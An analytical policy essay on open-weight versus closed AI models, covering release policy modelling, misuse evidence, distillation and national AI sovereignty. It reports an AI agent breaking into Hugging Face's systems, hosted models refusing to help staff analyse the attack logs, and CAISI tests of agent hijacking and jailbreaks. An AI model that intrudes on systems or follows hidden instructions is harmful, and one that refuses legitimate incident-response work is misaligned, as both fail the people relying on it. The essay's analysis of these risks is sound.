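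The two also looked at different models. Epoch published its October figure before K3.1 Pro's weights were released. The weights might not have changed the figure much, because Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before release (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

The size of the gap also depends on the date of measurement. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind a month later, although neither it nor the closed model it had matched had changed. A gap measured this way grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Epoch's average over several months is less sensitive to the date.

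All these figures may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. They include only closed models that the public can use, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Developers can also train, deliberately or not, on the questions in public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a study of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed by four to six months on public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on those with secret questions. The longer estimate may be the better guide for a hospital or ministry whose work resembles no published test.

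## Whom it delays when a model is withheld

In July 2026, reports circulated that some American officials wanted to stop US companies from using Chinese open models. More than 200 companies and organisations responded with an open letter dated 24 July, which Microsoft posted as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories included Nvidia, Amazon, Google and Meta, but not Anthropic. OpenAI's name appeared on the longer list that Microsoft published, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026).

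The signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to find weaknesses and rehearse their response. Many outside researchers can examine an open model, whereas a closed one may fail in ways that nobody outside the company can detect. Relying on a few closed models means that one breach or failure affects many users. The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that altered copies are hard to trace. To address this, they favor protections against demonstrated harms over a ban.

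Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July that the company had never asked for a ban either. Forbidding legitimate American businesses to use Chinese models would do little for security, because people planning attacks are unlikely to be among them. Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models, which it could do without publishing anything. He also worries about cyber and biological attacks, for which open models may be riskier because nobody can monitor them or take them back.

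Amodei agreed with the signatories that open models help competition and give customers more control, but did not agree that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while protecting a population from it would take years. Amodei wants governments to require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

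Critics saw a commercial motive. Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist quoted by The Next Web, said open weights compete with Anthropic's "corporate economic strategy". That is true, but many signatories sell the chips and cloud services used to run open models, so their interests are just as commercial. The two sides mainly disagree about who gains most when a developer publishes a model.

### A model of the delay

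Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* turns this disagreement into quantities that someone could in principle measure. A developer has a model that is useful for both attack and defence, and can choose one of four policies:

- controlled access, in which it hosts the model or admits only selected users
- a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model before the public does
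- safeguarded open weights, which it publishes at once with default safeguards against misuse
- minimally restricted open weights, which it publishes at once with few such safeguards

Three groups want the model. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, may be able to steal the weights, copy a hosted model's abilities or use a foreign equivalent. Defenders include the many people who maintain software and protect networks, often on small budgets. Opportunists have few resources and use whatever is easy to get.

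If the developer withholds the model, adversaries and defenders look for a substitute. Commey assumes that each group finds one at a constant yearly rate, λ. The chance of having a substitute after *t* years is then 1 − e^(−λt), and the average wait is 1/λ years. Commey chose the baseline rates, 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, as illustrations and did not estimate them from data.

Publishing the model helps only those who would not otherwise have had a substitute by then. Commey's Proposition 2 therefore gives the added capability as *q*e^(−λt), where *q* is the model's usefulness to the group. If *q* is 1 for every group, the values after one year are as follows.

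| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Chance of having one after a year | Capability that release adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 1.05 years | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunists | Very long | Close to zero | Nearly 1 |

Release adds more to the capability of defenders than to that of sophisticated adversaries, as the letter's signatories would expect. It adds most to that of opportunists, who had almost no other way to get it. The total gain does not show whether release does more good than harm, because the same gain may do far more harm in one group's hands than it prevents in another's.

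Whether release adds more to adversaries or to defenders also depends on the time period and the assumptions. Commey's full baseline makes the model slightly more useful to adversaries, with a *q* of 1.10 against 0.95 for defenders. Release adds marginally more to adversaries after six months, but the order changes at about seven months, and after a year release adds 0.47 to defenders and 0.43 to adversaries. In a more extreme example, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to adversaries as to defenders. Release then adds 0.68 to adversaries and 0.61 to defenders after a year. Amodei's worry about biology is of this kind.

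Proposition 1 measures the value of access over the whole future instead of at a single date, giving less weight to later access. With a discount rate of ρ, a group that finds substitutes at rate λ gets access worth λ/[ρ(λ + ρ)]. At the baseline discount rate of 0.35, adversaries keep 73 per cent of the value of having the model from the start, and defenders keep 67 per cent. Withholding gives adversaries an advantage whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders, but at these rates the advantage is only six percentage points.

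### When publishing beats control

People who favour release often say that China will get the capability anyway. Proposition 3 gives the speed at which that argument succeeds. It uses a simplified version of the model, in which each extra unit of capability does the same amount of harm, and finds that publishing beats controlled access once the adversaries' rate exceeds

λ* = ρθ/(1 − θ).

θ is how much worse publishing would be than control if adversaries would never get a substitute, divided by the harm they would do if they had the model from the first day. If θ is 0.6, the threshold is 0.525 a year. The baseline rate of 0.95 is above that, so the developer should publish. If θ is 0.8, the threshold rises to 1.4 and the developer should keep control.

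There may be no threshold. If opportunists would do enough damage, θ is 1 or more, and control is better however quickly adversaries find a substitute. If the benefits of wide access are large enough, θ is zero or less, and publishing is better even if adversaries would never find one. "China will get it anyway" is therefore an incomplete argument for release, because it concerns only adversaries, one of the three groups.

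### A head start for defenders

A defender-first window looks like a good compromise, and vetted programmes such as Project Glasswing already give selected defenders early access. But having the model protects nobody until defenders have found the flaws, tested the repairs and installed them. They have to finish before adversaries get a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. Proposition 5 gives the probability that they do:

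[μ/(μ + λ)] × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)]

Here λ is the adversaries' rate, μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, and τ is the length of the window in years. At the baseline, μ is 2.5, so defenders need about five months on average. The table compares this with another of Commey's examples, in which defenders need two years on average and adversaries find a substitute in three months.

| Length of window | Success at baseline rates | Success with slow defenders and fast adversaries |
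|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 18% | 3% |
| 3 months | 42% | 8% |
| 1 year | 70% | 11% |
| No limit | 72% | 11% |

Extending the window beyond a year hardly helps, because by then either the defenders have finished or an adversary has usually found a substitute. Faster repairs would help more. The prospects look much worse for biology than for software. If protection takes three years on average and adversaries find substitutes at the baseline rate, defenders succeed only about a quarter of the time, even with an unlimited window.

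### Each policy wins somewhere

In Commey's full version, harm rises faster as attackers' lead grows. This version also adds the wider benefits of access and a one-time penalty for irreversible releases. Commey ran it with 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

| Policy | Baseline score (higher is better) | Share of combinations it wins | Where it tends to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% | Fairly high misuse, valuable wide access |
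| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% | Moderate misuse |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | Severe misuse, slow adversaries |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% | Very low misuse |

These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on which assumptions Commey allows. Controlled access comes out best in 7.7 per cent of combinations when the ranges are narrow and 32.3 per cent when they are wide. The best window at the baseline lasts 1.72 years, but Commey capped the length at two years, so the figure does not show how long a real window should be.

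The amount of opportunistic misuse matters more than the adversaries' speed. Controlled access wins 2.5 per cent of the combinations with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2 per cent of those with the most. Its share falls from 25.3 per cent with the slowest adversaries to 12.9 per cent with the fastest. This is also why removable safeguards can be worth having. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries remove them, but that the safeguards still deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse and make defenders 13 per cent less effective.

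The model makes several simplifications that could change the ranking. It treats a substitute as either adequate or useless, although a substitute may be good at finding software flaws and bad at carrying out a long intrusion. It does not account for leaks from the selected defenders. The baseline also assumes that everyone can use a published model immediately, although few could run one as large as Kimi K3. In a variant with delays, where defenders and adversaries receive the weights at the same time, immediate safeguarded release beats the window only if defenders start using the model before adversaries do.

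Perhaps the most important omission is the publication of a comparable open model, which equips everyone on the same day. If one reliably appears about six months after each closed model, in line with recent gaps, withholding the closed model delays all three groups by no more than that. The value of withholding then depends on how much protection defenders can install in that time. The UK's AI Security Institute warns that the shrinking gap leaves defenders less time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

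### Evidence of misuse

Nobody has measured Commey's rates, and the evidence on misuse is skewed toward hosted models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, finds that reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks have become more frequent and detailed, but that systematic data on harm remain limited for most risks. Many of the detailed reports come from companies that host models, such as Anthropic's account of the Chinese state-sponsored group that used one in 2025. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a developer that publishes weights cannot tell when someone misuses them. A longer list of incidents involving hosted models therefore does not show that open models are safer. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), it is still unclear how much risk open models add to what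 closed ones already pose.

Researchers know more about safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which less than 20 cents' worth of extra training undermined a model's refusals. It worked on an open model from Meta and, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, on a closed one. Gomes concludes that restricting downloads leaves the underlying weakness in place. This is true, but a company that hosts a model, unlike one that publishes it, can inspect the training examples or stop offering fine-tuning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends judging an open model by what it can do after someone has deliberately trained it for harm.

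OpenAI ran tests of this kind before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the larger model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on practical biology knowledge. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, so on that measure, withholding gpt-oss would have denied a determined attacker very little.

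Size gives some protection against opportunists. Because the largest open models are costly to run and retrain, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* expects their misuse to come mostly from well-resourced groups. But within about a year, models small enough to run on a gaming computer reach the same level. Opportunists can also rent a large open model, though the host can choose to monitor them. Commey reports that the UK's AI Security Institute used advertised prices to estimate the cost of one long test on a simulated network at about $85 with a closed Claude model and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

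The best evidence that filters can delay defenders comes from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into its systems. OpenAI later traced the intrusion mainly to an unreleased research model it had been testing with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face's staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. They first tried commercial hosted models, which refused to help because the records contained real attack code. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, running on their own machines, which also kept sensitive evidence inside the company.

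This is only one case, and nobody has published how much delay the refusals caused or compared the models on the same records. The intruder was also a model that OpenAI had withheld from the public, so keeping its weights private did not prevent it from doing damage. Hugging Face recommended keeping a vetted open model ready for work that hosted models refuse, but did not conclude that hosted models should drop their safeguards. Commey suggests that providers could also offer identified emergency responders a special mode, with every action logged and reviewed afterwards.

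### Copying a model through its answers

A company that keeps its model's weights private still has to show customers the model's answers. Those answers are enough for distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the answers of a stronger "teacher". Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but American companies object when competitors distill those models in breach of their terms.

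Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 700 exchanges per account, which would not be unusual for a busy programmer. Anthropic found the campaigns by looking for the same narrow kinds of request across many accounts. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In September three US agencies, including the National Security Agency and the FBI, accused six Chinese companies of making distillation the core of their development strategy (reported in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*).

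Sources disagree about how much of Chinese progress comes from distillation. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, cites an American official who calls industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers call it one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. The documents show that distillation is widespread in Chinese industry, but they can't establish how much it has contributed to Chinese progress.

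There are technical reasons to doubt that a model trained only on another model's answers acquires all of its abilities. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) argues that a student model can approach its teacher's test scores and still do much worse on long tasks, where it has to recover from its own mistakes. A model that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time completes 100 steps without an error about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time. This may be one reason why open models trail further in hacking than in general ability.

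Companies can also make copying harder by hiding the model's reasoning or slowing suspicious accounts. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), another Reuters story, reports that such measures have helped to delay Z.ai's next flagship model. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power. Both claims come from anonymous sources, but they suggest that the adversaries' rate in Commey's model depends partly on policy.

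If distillation defences and chip controls halved that rate to 0.475, only 38 per cent of adversaries would have a substitute after a year. Release would then add 0.62 to adversaries and 0.50 to defenders, which strengthens the case for withholding. But many defenders depend on the same Chinese models, as Hugging Face did with GLM 5.2. If the defenders' rate halved as well, release would again add more to defenders (0.70) than to adversaries (0.62). Slowing the supply of open models therefore helps to delay attackers relative to defenders only if defenders can get suitable models elsewhere.

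Anthropic warns that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. The July letter's signatories defend distillation as a legitimate technique but want targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful extraction, and Amodei agrees in his reply.

### Displaced risks and permanent ones

Gomes argues more broadly that if governments restrict open models without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to unapproved tools, foreign cloud services and providers outside Western rules, where officials can see less of what they do. In a survey by the research firm Gartner, 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that their employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This is good evidence that employees get around bans, but weaker evidence about open weights, because many public AI tools are hosted services whose providers can still monitor their use.

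Gomes would allow wide distribution of weights and put the controls in the chips. New chips would keep signed records of large training runs, tie the most capable models to approved machines and check in regularly with a licensing authority. A chip that failed to check in would lose some functions. Gomes accepts that older chips would keep working for years without these controls. Anyone who had already downloaded a dangerous model could run it on those chips, so the proposal would control future models more effectively than published ones.

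The strongest reply to both Gomes and the July letter is that a developer cannot recall a dangerous model after publishing its weights. If it withholds a harmless one, it can still publish the weights a month later, though defenders will have lost that month. Waiting is therefore worth something while tests may still reveal a serious danger. Commey's baseline accounts for this with a one-time penalty of 0.38 on safeguarded open release. If the penalty were about 0.73, controlled access would do as well as immediate safeguarded release. Nobody knows which figure is nearer the truth, and a single catastrophic attack could make both far too low.

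The permanence of an open release matters less when a comparable model is already available to download, as with gpt-oss. Most of the irreversible risk comes from the first open model to reach a dangerous new level, and in 2026 that model is likely to be Chinese. An American company that withholds its own weights can delay such a release but can't prevent it. Amodei accepts that safety testing would have to be global to work, and thinks Beijing might cooperate on biological weapons because they endanger China too. Moonshot weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits before publishing it, which suggests that at least one Chinese developer already sees a reason to hold some abilities back.

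## What recipient countries control, and what can be taken away

Most of the people debating when to withhold a model are AI developers or regulators. But a health ministry that wants AI to sort patient letters needs to know what it will still control after it has bought the servers, signed the contract or downloaded the model.

| | Licensed chips | Purchased services | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
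| Who can cut access off? | Washington can stop later shipments, but installed chips keep running | The provider or its government, within days | Nobody, for copies already downloaded |
| Who sees the data? | Whoever runs the data centre | The provider, and sometimes its home authorities | Whoever runs the machines |
| Whose rules apply? | US export rules and local law | The provider's terms, its home law and local law | The developer's licence and local law |
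| Who can inspect or change the system? | The owner chooses the software but cannot alter the chip | The provider; buyers can test answers and adjust settings | The user, though the training data usually stays secret |
| Who answers for harm? | The operator; exporters answer for breaches of export law | Provider and buyer, as the contract divides it | In practice, the user |

A buyer that mixes routes changes what it controls and what it can lose. A ministry that downloads Qwen and runs it on Amazon's cloud can retrain the model however it likes, but Amazon can still close its account.

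Providers can promise to resist a cut-off. RUSI notes that Microsoft has said it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its European services. The promise is worth having, but lawsuits take months, and the June order on Anthropic's models took effect immediately. Unless a judge quickly blocked such an order, European customers would lose access while the case went on.

Users who download a model's weights have the least protection when something goes wrong. *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, AI Singapore's public description of a model funded by Singapore's government, warns that the model "has not been aligned for safety" and disclaims all liability for its use. If a clinic in Surabaya used the model and it gave a patient the wrong dosage, a court might not accept the disclaimer, but the clinic would have to sue a foreign publisher that gave the model away for free. A paying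 customer at least has a contract, although suppliers usually cap the damages they will pay.

### Four meanings of AI sovereignty

*An Open Door*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, loosely defines a sovereign AI ecosystem as a country's efforts to develop, control and govern its own AI without depending entirely on foreign support. The EU's Joint Research Centre defines digital sovereignty as a capacity for "strategic independence" while staying open to global networks, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). These definitions are so broad that a government can claim sovereignty after doing any of four quite different things.

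A recipient country can own the hardware. For most countries, this means buying American chips, under licence if they need one. The country then decides who uses the chips, within the licence conditions, and keeps them if relations with Washington worsen, but it has no right to buy the next generation.

A recipient country can host AI on its own territory. Cloud companies readily offer local hosting where there is enough demand, and it puts the building under local law. But an American provider can still switch the service off from abroad. Under the US CLOUD Act, American authorities can also require American companies to hand over data they control, wherever they store it. The building may also be at risk. Convergencia Latina (2026) reported Iranian drone attacks on three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. A bank that could not legally move its data abroad would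 have had fewer ways to keep operating after the attacks.

Only the open route lets every recipient country hold a model's weights, although a developer could privately license a closed model's weights to one government.

A recipient country can also train its own model, but none of the routes provides everything this requires, because training takes more than chips. In Britain, companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK plan a "fully sovereign frontier AI model", RUSI reports. Most national models, though, are foreign open models with some extra training. The Qwen model that Singapore adopted in 2025 had already been trained on 36 trillion tokens, and training for the Singapore version added 100 billion, or about 0.3 per cent.

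### Singapore's changing suppliers

AI Singapore, a national research programme, makes the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages. A S$70 million government programme (a little over US$50 million) funds these and a second family of models, according to *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* (Tan, 2025). TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports that AI Singapore moved from Meta's Llama to Qwen in November 2025, and that Alibaba helped with the training. AI Singapore has not committed itself to Chinese models alone. *National Multimodal LLM Programme*, from IMDA, the Singaporean agency that supports the work, lists Google's Gemma, Llama and Qwen as bases. The newest models, described in AI Singapore's *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), use Nvidia's Nemotron 3 instead.

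The computing for the extra training was cheap. AI Singapore's published chip counts and hours for each stage add up to roughly 13,000 H200 chip-hours for two models, one with 30 billion weights and one with 120 billion. Renting the chips at $3 an hour would cost about $40,000. That excludes staff, data collection and failed experiments, which probably account for far more of the budget.

The larger model's average score across seven Southeast Asian languages rose from 49 to 63 on SEA-HELM, AI Singapore's own test. Its Burmese score rose from 5 to 31 and its Tamil score from 22 to 56. The smaller model's results were less even, and its score for cultural knowledge in Tamil fell from 10 to 3.

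Singapore still depends on Nvidia for almost every part of this work. Nvidia made the base model, the larger "teacher" model that guided the later training, the chips and much of the training software. AI Singapore also kept Nvidia's tokenizer, which divides text into tokens and produces about five times as many in Khmer, Lao and Tamil as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer. A Khmer user can therefore fit about a fifth as much text into a request of the same length, and would pay about five times as much for the same text to a host that charges by the token. More Khmer training data would not fix this. Replacing the tokenizer would mean changing parts of the model that Nvidia had already trained, and AI Singapore left that for later.

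Singapore has changed its main supplier twice in less than a year. It can do this because it has its own training data, its own test and engineers who know how to use both. No foreign supplier can withdraw those skills, which the digital ministry lists first among the programme's achievements (MDDI, 2026). The ministry also names Singapore's central bank and the Indonesian technology company GoTo among the users.

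### Latam-GPT

Chile launched Latam-GPT, a $550,000 project, in February 2026, according to AFP's *Latam-GPT* (2026). The country's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) contributed about $300,000 and the regional development bank CAF about $250,000, according to Tech Policy Press' *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities*. Universities, libraries and public bodies in at least eight countries gave data or other help.

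The model is the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which CENIA trained on another 300 billion tokens of Spanish, Portuguese and English, according to *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026). This added about 2 per cent to the roughly 15 trillion tokens Meta had used. Llama 3.1 was nineteen months old when CENIA's model launched. CENIA tells users that they must also accept Meta's licence.

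CENIA trained the first version of Latam-GPT on Amazon's cloud. Later versions will run on a $4.5 million supercomputer in northern Chile, according to bne IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty*. Domestically owned hardware will then replace computing rented from a foreign company, but Chile will still need someone else's base model unless it raises far more money.

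Adoption is a more immediate problem than either. In the summer of 2026, LatamGPT's page on Hugging Face showed 891 downloads. One download can serve a whole company, so this is not a count of users, but it is a small number for a region of more than 600 million people. Alejandro Barros, a professor at the University of Chile, told AFP that the model has "no chance" against the major ones. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which developers wait for users and users wait for better tools. Public bodies may be able to break this cycle, and several Chilean municipalities are testing the model as a way to reduce school dropout. The project cost $550,000, so it does not need many such uses to be worthwhile. It would not be worthwhile if governments treated it as a replacement for the stronger models their hospitals and companies also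 need.

### Europe's much larger plan

The European Commission presented its Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June 2026, nine days before the order on Anthropic's models. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists the main sums as €120 billion for chips, €200 billion for data centres by 2036, €100 billion for cloud services, AI and very large computing centres, and €2 billion for open source. Most of these sums are targets for money the Commission hopes to mobilise, much of it private.

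One of the two proposed laws, the Cloud and AI Development Act, aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*. It would also create four assurance levels for cloud services that public bodies buy. American companies could still meet the lower two, where most public demand lies, according to *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*, by the law firm William Fry. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, concedes that the top levels would be very hard for them to reach while the CLOUD Act remains in force. In tenders, bidders could earn up to 15 of 120 points for the value they add in Europe, so an American company that led by 16 points on everything else would still win.

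Critics attack the proposal from both sides. Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), by Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion, concludes that the law would probably preserve the status quo, partly because it treats dependence as an information security problem. ICLE's *Europe's Sovereignty Stack*, from a law and economics centre, objects that the highest levels are meant to provide insulation from foreign law and suppliers, which Europe can't realistically get for advanced chips and frontier models. Both criticisms can be right, since a hospital could keep its records away from American courts by using a French cloud company that still fills its data centre with Nvidia chips. The proposal deals with the third question in the table, whose rules apply, much better than with the first.

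Europe also has its own open models. Portugal's AMALIA builds on one of them, EuroLLM-9B, according to the *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026). This avoids relying on an American or Chinese base model, but EuroLLM-9B has 9 billion weights, and Kimi K3 is about 300 times larger.

### Qatar and Cameroon

Qatar has chosen to own hardware, through a deal with Washington for chips worth tens of billions of dollars. It will own only the third reserved for its national company QAI, up to 100,000 chips, and will host them at home under US conditions and monitoring. If shipments stopped after those chips arrived, QAI would still have a great deal of computing power. Assuming they were B300s, 100,000 chips could hold about 12,500 copies of Kimi K3.

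Cameroon has chosen a far smaller system. Its pilot model for civil servants runs on an IBM mainframe and was trained on the government's own data, the head of its IT agency told Semafor. The government can keep sensitive files in the country without negotiating for thousands of chips. But it still depends on IBM for maintenance and replacement parts, and a small model will not do everything a hosted frontier model can.

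### Whether open models end dependence

Holding the weights protects a country from losing the AI it already uses. If foreign suppliers boycotted the country, though, its AI would gradually fall behind.

Such a boycott is much harder to organise for models than for chips. American, Chinese and European developers all publish weights, so a country that loses one source can usually switch to another, and Singapore has already switched by choice. If Beijing restricted releases, Nemotron and Amazon's Ergo would still be available. Advanced chips have far fewer alternative sources, and a single government can hold up most of the world's supply.

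Open models therefore leave a country dependent mainly on whoever supplies its computing power. This is an improvement for a country that already owns servers, because it would have years to react if its supply were cut off. A country that rents servers gains less, because its provider can close its account, as Amazon could have done to CENIA during training.

A ministry with its own copy of a model also has to maintain it, which means noticing each flaw, finding a fix and installing it. The provider of a hosted model does this for its customers. A government without the staff for maintenance may be safer using a hosted model for ordinary work and keeping a downloaded one ready in case the service stops.

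### Whether models carry their makers' values

Some of what people call a model's values is ignorance that comes from its training data. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* tested models in Spanish on local culture. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini scored 88.0 on questions about Spain and 81.5 on questions about Latin America, and a small Llama model scored 76.0 and 69.2. Regional specialisation does not guarantee better results. PatagonIA, a model specialised in Chilean Spanish, did no better than medium-sized general-purpose models.

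The gaps can be far larger in languages the developer neglected. On SEA-HELM, where a score of zero means no better than guessing, Nvidia's 120-billion-weight model scored zero on cultural questions in Burmese before AI Singapore trained it and 38 afterwards.

Much of the evidence on political content comes from the US government. In September 2025 CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. Semafor mentions a test in which China's position on Taiwan's chip industry appeared in the answers of a research assistant built on DeepSeek. That kind of slant could do more harm than a refusal, because an economist reading the answer might not notice it.

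CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as agents using American frontier models. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

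These results deserve a careful reading. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced them as proof that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", while his department was preparing to sell American AI abroad. A ministry in Nairobi could apply the same warning to OpenAI's models. CAISI is instructed to look for malign influence from adversaries' models, so it measured Chinese narratives but not American ones. The fourfold ratio also doesn't measure how often a buyer's staff would encounter those narratives, which depends on what they ask.

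CAISI's later work suggests that a model's country of origin is a poor guide to its security. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against this Chinese open model. It resisted CAISI's custom attacks for longer than other open models did, though not as long as closed American ones. Publishing a result this favourable to a Chinese developer makes CAISI's criticisms more credible.

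Those criticisms were still substantial. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of the ten tasks that involved building a working exploit, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models. However, CAISI tested the American models with their providers' extra filters switched on, while it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers from downloaded weights. The comparison is fair for a ministry choosing between a service with filters and a download without them, but it is weaker evidence about the models themselves, since the ministry could add its own filters.

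The 2025 findings on DeepSeek don't establish how newer Chinese models handle political content, and the assessment of GLM-5.2 did not cover it. The China analyst Samm Sacks, whom Semafor cites, argues that Chinese open models do not censor uniformly and that some answer questions abroad that they might not answer in China. *Noema* magazine points out that Western models have built-in behaviours too and that users can at least adjust an open Chinese model.

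But someone has to find a slant before they can correct it, and none of SEA-HELM's eight categories measures political slant. That is a significant gap for a region where several governments dispute China's claims in the South China Sea. A foreign ministry could write two hundred questions about its own borders, history and treaties, in its own languages, and put them to every model it was considering, including American ones. If a hosted model did badly, the ministry could only complain or choose another, whereas it could use an open model's failures to retrain it.

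## How far each route has spread capability

Researchers track the spread of frontier AI by counting people, conversations, downloads, tokens and chips. Each count measures some routes much better than others, and no single statistic shows how far a route has spread frontier AI.

### People who use AI

Microsoft publishes the broadest count, a quarterly estimate of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) reports that the estimate covers 147 economies and starts from anonymised records of activity on more than a billion Windows devices. Microsoft then adjusts for other devices and operating systems, internet access and population, according to its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026).

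In the second quarter of 2026, 18.8 per cent of working-age people worldwide used AI, up from 17.8 per cent in the first, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). That is roughly a billion of the world's 5.3 billion or so working-age people. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) reports that the United States ranked only 21st.

| Country | Share using AI, second quarter of 2026 | Tier under the AI Diffusion Rule |
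|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 73.3% | Middle |
| Singapore | 64.3% | Middle |
| France | 49.6% | Top |
| Qatar | 43.5% | Middle |
| South Korea | 40.6% | Top |
| United States | 33.0% | Not applicable |
| Japan | 24.7% | Top |
| Thailand | 13.4% | Middle |

The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited chip sales to the UAE and Singapore, the two countries where the largest share of people use AI, but not to companies in Japan. How far the US government trusts a country evidently has little to do with how many of its people use AI. The Gulf chip deals don't explain the UAE's lead either. In the second half of 2025, before most of the licensed chips could have arrived, 64.0 per cent of people in the UAE already used AI, and Singapore reached 60.9 per cent in the same period without any such deal.

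Nearly all the people in this count use hosted services. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) covers selected websites and apps, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and leaves out AI features inside other software. A nurse who uses a downloaded model on the hospital's own server would not be counted. The measure is therefore biased towards the market route. Many of these people pay nothing, but free accounts still fit best under market diffusion because a company decides whom to serve.

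Microsoft counts someone who asked one question in three months the same as a programmer who works with a model all day. Its coverage is also thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China, and it gives some countries a regional average. Microsoft estimates that Iran's share of users grew by 31 per cent between early 2025 and early 2026, despite the American embargo on chips. The estimate for Iran is one of the least reliable, so it isn't good evidence that a country cut off from hardware can still adopt AI.

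Most of these users are probably not using a frontier model either. Anthropic (2026) reported in June that Opus, one of its most capable models, served 54 per cent of sessions in its programming tool but only 10 per cent of other conversations. The billion users show how far AI in general has spread, but far fewer people regularly use the best models.

Cumulative totals are an even looser measure. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* counted more than 1.2 billion people who had used AI tools in less than three years, including those who tried a chatbot once and stopped.

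### Electricity, income and language

AI use in the richer countries of the Global North reached 28.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 16.2 per cent in the Global South. Microsoft describes the gap as widening, and it did grow from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6. But the ratio barely changed, with people in the North 1.75 times as likely as people in the South to use AI in early 2025 and 1.78 times as likely in mid-2026.

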